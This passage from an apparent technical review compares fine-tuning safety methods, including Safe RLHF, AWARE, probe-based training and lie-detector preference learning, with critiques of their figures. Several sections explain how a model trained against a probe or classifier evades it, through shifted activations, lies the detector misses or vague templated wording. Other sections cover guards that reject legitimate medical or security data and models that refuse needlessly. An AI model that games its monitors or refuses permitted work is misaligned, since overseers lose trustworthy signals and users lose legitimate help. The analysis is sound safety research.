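Step 4 weights each response by its score minus the mean score, divided by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update favours the first two responses over the others. If all four responses are equally harmful, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, which is why step 3 is needed.

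AWARE has no reference model, so it can make an unsafe model safer. By contrast, Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of the starting model limits their method.

The gate can't work as printed. With the published settings it is

gate = (1 − 3 × e^(−standard deviation)) × (1 − mean²)

and a negative result counts as zero. Four scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the first factor is never higher than about −0.8. The gate would always be zero, leaving ordinary fine-tuning plus the refusals from step 3. Yet Bhatt and colleagues plot a gate that starts high and falls during training, so their code presumably uses a different formula.

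They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, replacing some with harmful ones from BeaverTails, and measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Constrained | AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.5% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 68.3% | 34.9% |

AWARE held up much better than constrained fine-tuning as the harmful share grew, but it was slightly worse on harmless data. At a 10% harmful share, its rate was lower for larger models, at 22.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 20.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The results don't include the models' rates before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of their original safety the models kept.

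Some of the remaining harm may come from the same delay that occurs with a judge. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the gate falls to zero as the mean safety score approaches 1, and they present this as a strength because training then becomes ordinary fine-tuning. But when a training example is harmful, a model that still refuses will be trained to imitate the harmful answer at full strength until its own responses become less safe.

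Replacing answers with refusals (step 3) accounts for more than half of AWARE's benefit. In one set of experiments with a 10% share, the harmful rate was 92.5% for plain fine-tuning, 65.2% for AWARE without step 3, and 33.7% for the full method. Raising the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.30 cut the rate to 5.8% but made the model's answers to ordinary tasks much worse.

The verifier's accuracy had little effect on the harmful rate. The rate was 37.3% with Llama-3.2-1B, which classified only 64.5% of BeaverTails examples correctly, and 33.5% with GPT-4o-mini, which classified 82.0% correctly. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to averaging over four responses, and argue that a verifier's errors appear as a larger standard deviation, which the gate treats as uncertainty. That works for random errors, but a verifier that consistently misses one kind of harm would give all four responses a high score,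 and the gate would treat the model as safe.

Neither team tested the other's method, and comparing numbers across the two papers is risky because their results differ widely even for a defence both tested, constrained fine-tuning. With roughly 10% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, Goel and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8.67% for Llama-3.2-3B, while Bhatt and colleagues report 32.7%. The setups differ in learning rate, number of passes and the judge that scored the answers, among other things, and any of these could have changed the result.

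## Experiments that train the model directly against a classifier

Most of the methods so far use a classifier's score as a weight that sets how strongly the model learns from an answer or how tightly a KL penalty constrains the model. A developer can also make the score the training objective, so that each update moves the model towards answers the classifier rates as safe. In some experiments, models that had complied with most harmful requests rarely did so after this training. But training on the score rewards any change that improves it, including changes that exploit the classifier's errors without removing the harmful behaviour.

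### From a weight to an objective

In adaptive regularization, the risk score is already a fixed number when the optimizer computes an update. No change to the model's weights can lower it for that batch, so the update has no tendency to fool the classifier. That changes if the score goes into the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × harm score of the model's own answer

The answer depends on the model's weights, so the update now also shifts those weights to lower the score. AWARE already does this in part by making the model's better-scoring answers more likely.

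Training against a guard model usually means reinforcement learning with a reward for low harm scores, because the guard model classifies text. A probe classifies activations, so the optimizer can calculate directly how each weight affects the score. This signal is more precise, but it also allows training to change the activations without changing what the model writes.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

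An early and influential version of this idea builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to earn a high reward. A single reward mixes helpfulness with safety, and the two often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked people to rank answers separately for each. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Training then aims for

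the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit by acting as a price on harm. The language model trains on reward minus λ × cost, and λ changes as training proceeds:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the third round of training, the limit was −3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. Suppose the model's answers have an average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then

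ln(new λ) = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08

and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average stayed at −1, λ would reach about 4 after ten updates, because each rise makes the next one larger. The cost would then make up 80% of the combined weight on reward and cost, up from 50%. If the average cost were −5 instead, the first update would lower λ to about 0.92 and shift the balance towards helpfulness.

The average comes from the model's current answers, so the multiplier changes with the model, unlike the scores that STAR-DSS computes in advance. The average is only as reliable as the cost model, which correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the third round.

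The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, it gave harmful answers to 2.45%. Both figures come from human labels, not from the cost model. In each round, people also labelled new answers from the latest model, and Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model on them, so the model was not trained against the same cost model throughout.

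In the first round, fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and safety than the changing multiplier. Using the logits of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost improved safety much less than using the purpose-built cost model. A guard that is good at sorting answers into safe and unsafe may therefore be a poor training target, possibly because its training never required it to rank two harmful answers by how bad they are.

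### What a limit on average cost permits

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −5 and the other five have a cost of +20. The average is −3.75, which meets the limit of −3 even though one answer in 20 is severely harmful. Lowering the limit leaves less room for such answers but doesn't rule them out, because very safe answers can always offset a few harmful ones.

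*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) changes both the cost model and how training enforces the limit. Its cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, and it gives a score from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues argue that ranking pairs of answers can push a safe answer's cost above zero because the other answer in the pair was even safer. They also report that the older cost model reacts to keywords. It rated as unsafe a reply that only warned the user that social engineering was "dangerous and unethical".

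In place of the changing multiplier, they use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average is over the limit:

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

The guarantee in the title holds because the model that maximises this formula must score at least as high as any model that stays within the limit. A model within the limit incurs no penalty, so the maximising model's penalty can't exceed its advantage in reward. If rewards lie between −R and R, that advantage is at most 2R, so the average cost can exceed the limit by at most 2R/λ. With R = 1 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.02. The published theorem gives R/λ, which is too small by a factor of two for rewards in that range.

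Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment instead of calculating it from the theorem, and real training may not find the maximum. They acknowledge that the guarantee limits only the average score. With a limit of 0.1, for example, one answer in ten could have the worst possible score if all the others scored zero. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's scores, so a harmful answer that the classifier rates as safe doesn't count towards the limit.

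Other successors change the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the distribution addresses rare severe failures more directly, because very safe answers can't cancel them out. Like the other methods, RAD depends on a cost model that recognises the failures.

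### Frozen and updated probes

*Safe RLHF* judges the text of an answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead trains models on probe scores alone, with no examples of refusals and no reward for good answers. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct, after removing an internal direction that controls refusal, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. The experiments therefore test whether probes can create safe behaviour, rather than preserve it during a customer's fine-tuning.

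The probes start from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The current model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. These are called on-policy completions because they come from the model in training.
2. A probe reads the activations at one layer for every token of the answers and gives each token a score z, where a positive z means harmful.
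3. The optimizer updates a LoRA correction to lower the scores, while a KL penalty limits changes on a separate set of ordinary instructions.
4. In the updated version, the probe trains further on the original 1,500 labelled answers, using the activations that the changed model now produces for them. In the frozen version, the probe stays as it was.

The loss on the scores is a hinge loss:

probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

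A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, and one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 0.5. At −1 or below, the loss is zero and no longer changes the model. The KL penalty, which the paper calls an anchor, covers only harmless instructions, so it protects general ability without holding the model to its old answers to harmful requests.

The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one. In a prefill attack, the attacker forces the answer to begin with a compliant phrase. The researchers tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any probe in the set does. They compared both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

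| Training | Llama, plain request | Llama, prefill | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| One frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| One updated probe | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

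With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, which put both on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. For example, if harmful tokens start with a score of 2 and harmless ones with −2, a shift in all activations that lowers every score by 3 changes the scores to −1 and −5. The loss is now zero, but the gap between the two groups is still 4, and the model's answers need not have changed.

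Updating the probe moves its boundary back between the two groups, which restores the loss. The model can no longer lower the loss by shifting both groups together, so the most likely remaining way to lower it is to write something different. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every step had a similar effect to updating the old one, which suggests that the effect depends on keeping the probe matched to the current activations.

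The models kept most of their general ability. With 16 updated probes, Llama's accuracy went from 61% to 62% on MMLU, from 50% to 56% on GSM8K and from 58% to 51% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Mistral lost one to three points on each. The researchers had chosen the least harmful checkpoint among those that kept at least 95% of the original average score, so a large overall loss was impossible. The tests were also small, with 100 questions each for GSM8K and IFEval.

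The loss doesn't specify what a safe answer should look like, and the models rarely learned to refuse. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers at the chosen checkpoints. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama described a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. StrongREJECT gives all these kinds of answers low scores, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the model handles the request well.

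New linear probes fitted to the trained models' activations separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. This suggests that training against a probe doesn't always hide the property from later probes. However, the main test used labelled answers from an existing dataset, so it doesn't measure how well a new probe would detect the harmful answers that the trained model still writes. In one harmless recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it can also react to a harmful topic when the answer is safe.

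The new safety was also easily lost in further fine-tuning, which is a serious weakness for a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama trained with 16 updated probes on 400 harmless conversations, and its score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training intact, went only from 0.11 to 0.12 on the same data. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small LoRA correction that made the model safe.

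In a separate experiment, the same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict its stated beliefs, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, unlike many answers in the harmfulness experiments.

### When training produces honesty and when it produces evasion

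Updating a probe prevents evasion through shifted activations, but a model can also evade a classifier through what it writes. Chittepu and colleagues derive a formula that shows how. For training with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and answers it harmfully the other 10%. A harmful answer earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0. The classifier assigns a cost of 1 to the harmful answers it catches and 0 to everything else, and λ is 2. The formula then gives these results:

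| Classifier's recall before training | KL strength β | Harmful answers after training | Flagged answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 37.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.2% |

In the second row, the flag rate falls from 9% to 0.1% while harmful answers almost quadruple. After training, the model's harmful answers are mostly ones the classifier misses, so the classifier's recall on this model drops from 0.9 to 0.003. This is over-optimization, where the score keeps improving after the behaviour it stands for has stopped improving. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real runs may never reach, but it shows why high recall and a strong KL penalty both help.

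In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested these conditions with deception in place of harmful compliance. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a probe on 5% of the data to serve as the lie detector, then used it when simulating people's preferences on the rest. They deliberately rewarded successful deception by assigning a value of 2 to undetected lies, 1 to truthful answers, and −1 to detected lies.

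They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two algorithms. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how a reward model ranks them. DPO learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. Three of the trained models illustrate the results:

| Algorithm | Detector's recall during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
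| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Deception rose sharply to over 85% with GRPO once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%, but with DPO it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because GRPO lets the model try answers and find ones that evade the detector, whereas DPO gives it one pair per question and little information about what makes a lie undetectable.

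The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector's recall was low. At a recall of about 70%, a low penalty produced around 90% undetected lies, while a high penalty brought deception close to zero. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Both recall levels came from the same detector, with thresholds set to allow false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% respectively. Accepting more false alarms during labelling can therefore determine whether training produces an honest model.

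These thresholds may not carry over to other settings. Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models that already had honesty training, and they counted only answers that contradict the information in the prompt as deceptive. A more capable reward model led to more deception at the same recall, so stronger systems might need better detectors.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes in reinforcement learning in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, both their results and Cundy and Gleave's show that training against a probe can lead the model to evade it, and that the outcome depends on the detector's quality, the algorithm and the regularization.

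The success of updated probes is consistent with this, because evasion requires different changes in the two experiments. Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its wording. With a very weak KL penalty, every answer followed a template of vague phrases such as "Initial reports suggest". A probe updated on old labelled answers might not catch such wording, because those answers don't contain it. New labels on the model's current answers, like those collected in each round of Safe RLHF, address the problem more directly.

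The incentives differ too. Cundy and Gleave rewarded the model more for an undetected lie than for the truth, while the experiments with updated probes didn't reward harmful answers. A customer's fine-tuning data may well reward them, and the results don't show whether updated probes would still work if it did.

### Why the training classifier can't be the final test

A classifier used as a training target gives misleadingly good results as a test, because training has favoured the answers the classifier misses. The frozen probes are the clearest example. A developer who judged those models by the probe loss would have seen a perfect result, even though StrongREJECT scores stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of frozen probe.

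The evidence for Certifiable Safe RLHF has a milder form of this problem. On 120 jailbreak prompts, its own cost model flagged 14 of its answers as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Human reviewers also favoured the newer method, but by a smaller margin. In 1,172 comparisons, they judged its answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The two tests used different prompts and measures, so the gap between them isn't a clean estimate of bias. In another check, though, Pandit and colleagues had people review 898 of the new model's answers that the cost model had passed, and 56 were unsafe.

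Many of the deceptive answers that Cundy and Gleave's detector missed still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. But a developer would need labelled answers from the new model to know where to set the threshold. Cundy and Gleave's recommendations for training with a detector include additional monitoring that is not used in the labelling.

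A separate test classifier helps only if its errors differ from those of the training classifier. In the second row of the calculation above, a guard that catches 90% of harmful answers, regardless of which ones the training classifier missed, would flag about 34% of the model's answers, while a guard with the same blind spots as the training classifier would flag 0.1%. Guards trained on the same dataset or with the same list of harm categories are likely to share some blind spots, so using a guard with a different name or architecture does not ensure that its errors differ.

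Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a set of prompts also tends to inflate that score. For harmfulness, the researchers who trained against probes chose checkpoints with one set of prompts and reported results on another. For honesty, they appear to have used the same 100 prompts for both. With 100 prompts, a single honesty score has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so picking the best of up to 30 checkpoints tends to select one that scored well partly by chance. The rise from 47% to 75% is too large to be due to chance alone, but a fresh set of prompts would probably show a smaller gain.

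## The cost in task performance, needless refusals and computing

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score but is useless, so a fair comparison of defences also has to measure what the model learned, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much computing the defence used. When the task is maths, simple filtering reduces accuracy only slightly and takes little computing. Needless refusals are harder to assess because the main papers on guard-steered fine-tuning report no figures for them.

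### Learning maths from mixed data

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tests eight methods on the same mixture of GSM8K maths problems, harmful PureBad examples and trusted safe examples, in a ratio of 9:1:1. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B is the guard for both filtering and STAR-DSS. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | HEx-PHI safety score | AdvBench safety score | GSM8K accuracy |
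|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Instruct | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Filtering | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| STAR-DSS | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |
| LISA | 83.94% | 96.54% | 16.68% |
| Deep Token | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% |

Safe Instruct is ordinary fine-tuning on the whole mixture, so its results show the effect of the safe examples without a guard. Filtering made the model safer than Safe Instruct did, without lowering its maths score. Compared with filtering, STAR-DSS, which weights each part of an answer by the guard's score, gave 9 more safe answers out of 330 on HEx-PHI and 17 more out of 520 on AdvBench. The gain is about one standard error on HEx-PHI and more than two on AdvBench, but each method had only one training run. The maths scores of filtering and STAR-DSS differ by six problems out of 1,319.

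The finer method helps more when the provider has no safe examples. In that setting, with 5% harmful data, STAR-DSS was far safer than filtering and scored slightly higher in maths (36.39% against 34.65%). Peng and colleagues chose the strength of its KL penalty from four values in this setting and on the same tests, so its results are probably slightly too favourable. Maths accuracy barely changed across the four values, as expected, because the penalty has almost no weight on text the guard rates safe.

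LISA and Deep Token also constrain training on harmless text. LISA alternates between training on the safe examples and training on the customer's data, with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their values at the last switch. The model can still learn the task, but its weights can move only a short distance between switches.

Deep Token's constraint depends on a token's position. Suppose training has made a token r times as probable as it was in the reference model. The remaining push towards that token, as a fraction of the push in ordinary fine-tuning, is

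2 / (1 + r^β)

where β is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for tokens after the fifth. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the push is down to 2% for the early tokens but still 89% for the later ones. A maths answer that needs a different opening is therefore hard to learn.

Slow learning can't fully explain Deep Token's result, though. Its MMLU score was 36.71%, compared with 47.54% for the original model, and a method that only slowed learning would have left that score roughly unchanged. As in the all-harmful test, its settings may not have suited the model. Peng and colleagues don't give the original model's GSM8K score, so it is unclear whether any of the methods improved the model's maths.

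### The utility of adaptive regularization

Goel and colleagues do report maths accuracy before fine-tuning, and it changes how their results look. They trained five models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its test problems:

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.66% | 65.81% | 68.98% | 69.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.38% | 73.62% | 75.06% | 77.18% |
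| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.55% | 62.77% | 64.97% | 65.49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.16% | 74.07% | 79.30% | 78.54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.67% | 66.64% | 72.86% | 70.21% |

Training on maths made four of the five models worse at maths, so those four would have done best without fine-tuning. The adaptive method beat plain fine-tuning mostly because the models forgot less. Its average of 72.2% was the same as the constrained method's.

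One likely cause is the training recipe, which used 20 passes over the data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy before comparing safety. They trained four models for five passes on each of four tasks with checkable answers, including GSM8K, and accuracy rose during training in nearly every case.

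Adaptive regularization slightly lowered performance on Alpaca, where a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Averaged over the five models and five shares of harmful data from 1% to 9%, the win rate was 71.3% for plain fine-tuning, 69.3% for the adaptive method and 68.2% for the constrained one. Goel and colleagues report slight improvements over plain fine-tuning at higher shares of harmful data. Averaged over the models, the adaptive method is ahead only at 7%, because of a single model, and is behind again at 9%.

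Neither test includes a run with the KL weight fixed at 0.9, so neither shows whether the classifier lets the model learn more than an equally safe fixed penalty would.

### Harmless data that a guard rejects

Maths data is easy for a guard classifier to assess, but medical, legal and security data are harder because they describe harm to help people treat, judge or prevent it. A pharmacist needs to know lethal doses, a fraud lawyer needs to know how a scheme worked, and a security engineer needs to read exploit code.

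*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models on 5,711 harmless and 3,063 harmful requests. The last column applies each model's error rates to a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful.

| Guard | Harmless requests passed | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless examples lost from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.08% | 96.09% | 4,249 |
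| Llama Guard 4 | 64.35% | 94.21% | 3,529 |
| WildGuard | 91.67% | 89.06% | 825 |
| Granite Guardian | 92.07% | 89.06% | 785 |

Even with Granite Guardian, about nine in ten of the discarded examples would be harmless. These rates may not hold for fine-tuning data. About 70% of the harmless requests come from two datasets made for testing guards, so they may be harder to classify than ordinary training prompts. None of the harmless sets focuses on medicine, law or security. The guards also read only the requests, while a training filter reads the answers too.

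An overall false positive rate may also not show which topics lose the most examples. Suppose a pharmacy chain submits 10,000 examples, 500 of them about overdoses, and the guard wrongly rejects 100 of the overdose examples and no others. The false positive rate is only 1%, but the model loses a fifth of its training examples about overdoses.

Weighting the loss keeps examples that filtering would remove, but the model still learns little from a passage that the guard wrongly rates as harmful.

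Guard developers can reduce false positives, but their guards often then miss more harmful requests. After supervised training alone, Huang and colleagues' guard, GuardAdvisor, passed 68.99% of harmless requests and caught 97.78% of harmful ones. After reinforcement learning on more varied and balanced data, it passed 95.08% of harmless requests but caught 85.95% of harmful ones, so the share it missed rose from 2.2% to about 14%.

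False positives can also make a fine-tuning run look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A developer who relied on its flag rate might stop the run because the model seemed to have become unsafe, when it had actually lost the ability to hold a conversation.

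### Needless refusals after training

Over-refusal in the finished model is a separate problem from a guard's false positives. *Shape it Up!* doesn't measure it, and Goel and colleagues don't report it among their main results. Maths and general knowledge scores are a poor substitute for measuring it, since a model could do well on both and still refuse to answer a harmless question such as how to kill a Python process.

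The risk of needless refusals probably differs between methods. Filtering only removes examples, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so neither directly teaches new refusals. Trusted safe examples do, if they pair harmful requests with refusals. AWARE could teach needless refusals more directly, because it replaces a training answer with a refusal when its verifier consistently rates the model's responses unsafe. If the verifier wrongly rates responses to a harmless medical question this way, the model learns to refuse that question.

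An over-refusal test would also help interpret results that look surprisingly good, such as the unexplained rise in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety scores after STAR-DSS training on harmful data alone. The improvement would be worth much less if the model also began refusing more harmless requests.

XSTest can measure needless refusals because it contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts. Running the safe ones before and after fine-tuning would reveal a large rise in refusals. Smaller changes need more data. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 340 answers from each model.

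### Counting guard calls

The cost of running a guard depends mostly on how often it scores each response. For 10,000 responses of 300 words each, the numbers are:

| Scoring interval | Calls per response | Total calls | Response words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 words | 60 | 600,000 | 91.5 million |
| Every 50 words | 6 | 60,000 | 10.5 million |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 10,000 | 3 million |

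The last column assumes that the guard rereads the response from the beginning at every call. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the guard's internal computations for the text it has already read. The guard then reads each response word only once, for a total of 3 million words however often it is called, but it still has to process the closing instruction and produce a verdict at every call.

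In a separate form of caching, STAR-DSS saves the guard's scores and reuses them on every pass. Without saved scores, ten passes that score every five words would take 6 million calls to the guard. For very large datasets, Peng and colleagues suggest having the guard score one batch while the model trains on the previous one.

At the speeds they measured on eight A40 GPUs, scoring 10,000 answers like those in PureBad every five words would take about 43 minutes with the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and 2 hours 18 minutes with the 8-billion-parameter version. Scoring every 15 words would cut the smaller model's time only to 35 minutes. In a test with misleading text at the end of each answer, the longer interval lowered the HEx-PHI safety score from 70.60% to 65.15%.

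Saved scores can't be reused when monitoring the model itself, but monitoring takes fewer guard calls. Detecting a rise in harm from 0.5% to 2% requires 3,100 responses per checkpoint, as calculated earlier, so testing 20 checkpoints takes 62,000 calls. That is about a tenth of what STAR-DSS needs for the dataset above. Generating the responses probably takes more computing than scoring them. Huang and colleagues found that their guard assessed a request in less than 5% of the time that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took to answer it.

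For adaptive regularization, memory is the main cost. Goel and colleagues give these figures relative to plain fine-tuning:

| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Adaptive, with probe | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| Adaptive, with probe and saved reference outputs | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Adaptive, with judge and saved reference outputs | 1.175 | 1.05 |

Memory use doubles when the reference model stays loaded beside the model being trained. The unchanged training time in the first two rows is surprising, since running a second model at every step takes extra computation.

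Saving the reference model's outputs in advance removes the second model but creates a large file. For each token position, the file must store one number for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Goel and colleagues estimate 74 GB for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000. At that rate, 10,000 examples would need about 2.5 TB. With LoRA, a developer could instead switch off the learned correction whenever the reference outputs are needed. This saves the memory but takes an extra run through the model at each step.

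### Whether safety has to cost capability

Goel and colleagues claim that the trade-off between safety and utility is "not fundamental" and arises from training objectives that don't adapt to risk. The theorems in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) are more compatible with this claim than its title suggests.

They analyse training on

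task loss + λ × loss on safety examples

with a fixed λ, and define the capability gap as the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest possible value. They prove that

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ share(x) × KL(safe answers to x, task answers to x)

where the sum covers only prompts x that appear in both the safety data and the task data, and share(x) is how often x appears in the safety data. If no prompt appears in both, the gap is zero. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn both sets of answers perfectly, which real models only approximate. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that safety must cost anything. It gives an upper limit on the cost, and proving a cost unavoidable would take a lower limit.

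The two datasets conflict directly when they pair the same prompt with different target answers. Suppose a request for exploit code is equally common in both, with a refusal in one and working code in the other. The loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability λ / (1 + λ), which is half the time at λ = 1 and 90% of the time at λ = 9. Adapting λ to the risk only changes which answer the model gives more often. Someone has to decide separately whether this customer should get exploit code.

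A fixed KL penalty on the customer's own prompts creates a similar conflict throughout the dataset, because it pulls every answer towards the reference model's. Goel and colleagues are right that relaxing the penalty on harmless prompts can reduce this conflict. But a provider can also avoid it by applying a fixed penalty to separate safety prompts instead.

The experiments on both sides are weak tests of the dispute. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions, treated that as its safety training, and later measured how well the model still fitted Orca's answers, not whether it refused harmful requests. As the theorem predicts, the capability gap was smallest for code data, whose prompts had little in common with Orca's. Keeping the weights close to the starting model limited learning more than training on safety examples did.

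In Goel and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, most models did not improve at maths, so there was no gain to weigh against safety. Phi lost 17 points in maths under the adaptive method, and its attack success rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Qwen2.5-3B did improve, and its results look like a trade-off between accuracy and safety. The constrained method gave higher accuracy than the adaptive one (72.86% against 70.21%) but also a higher attack success rate (20.00% against 13.33%).

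Ordinary fine-tuning provides better evidence that safety and task performance can coexist. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs on harmless tasks, the final checkpoints generally had the highest task accuracy. For both 8-billion-parameter models, these checkpoints were also about as safe on average as the original model, as measured by Llama Guard 3. The runs used no adaptive objective, so training without one doesn't always force a trade-off either. The mixed GSM8K experiment is further evidence, because removing harmful examples improved safety without lowering maths accuracy. Neither experiment tested the case where a customer's legitimate work requires answers that the guard would reject.

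## Studies that track safety from checkpoint to checkpoint

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had finished models answer harmful requests, scored the answers, and found that some models were about as safe as the originals. A developer can run the same kind of test during training, on saved copies of the model called checkpoints. In the studies so far, such tests usually detected a loss of safety at about the time it happened and rarely before. Some testing methods missed it altogether.

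### The procedure

1. Choose a fixed set of test prompts before training starts, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals and have it answer every prompt.
3. Score the answers with a guard or another judge.
4. Compare the scores with the original model's scores on the same prompts.
5. If safety has held up, continue training. If it hasn't, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or repair the model and test it again.

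In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) introduce DRIFTCHECK, a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts for tracking safety across fine-tuning. They run it before and after fine-tuning and report how many unsafe prompts the model refuses and how likely toxicity detectors are to flag its answers. These detectors mainly look for abusive language, so polite instructions for laundering money could go unflagged. A fixed prompt set also misses behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger.

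Test conditions have to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety measurements shift, often substantially, with settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A developer who changes the temperature between checkpoints could mistake its effect for a change in the model's safety.

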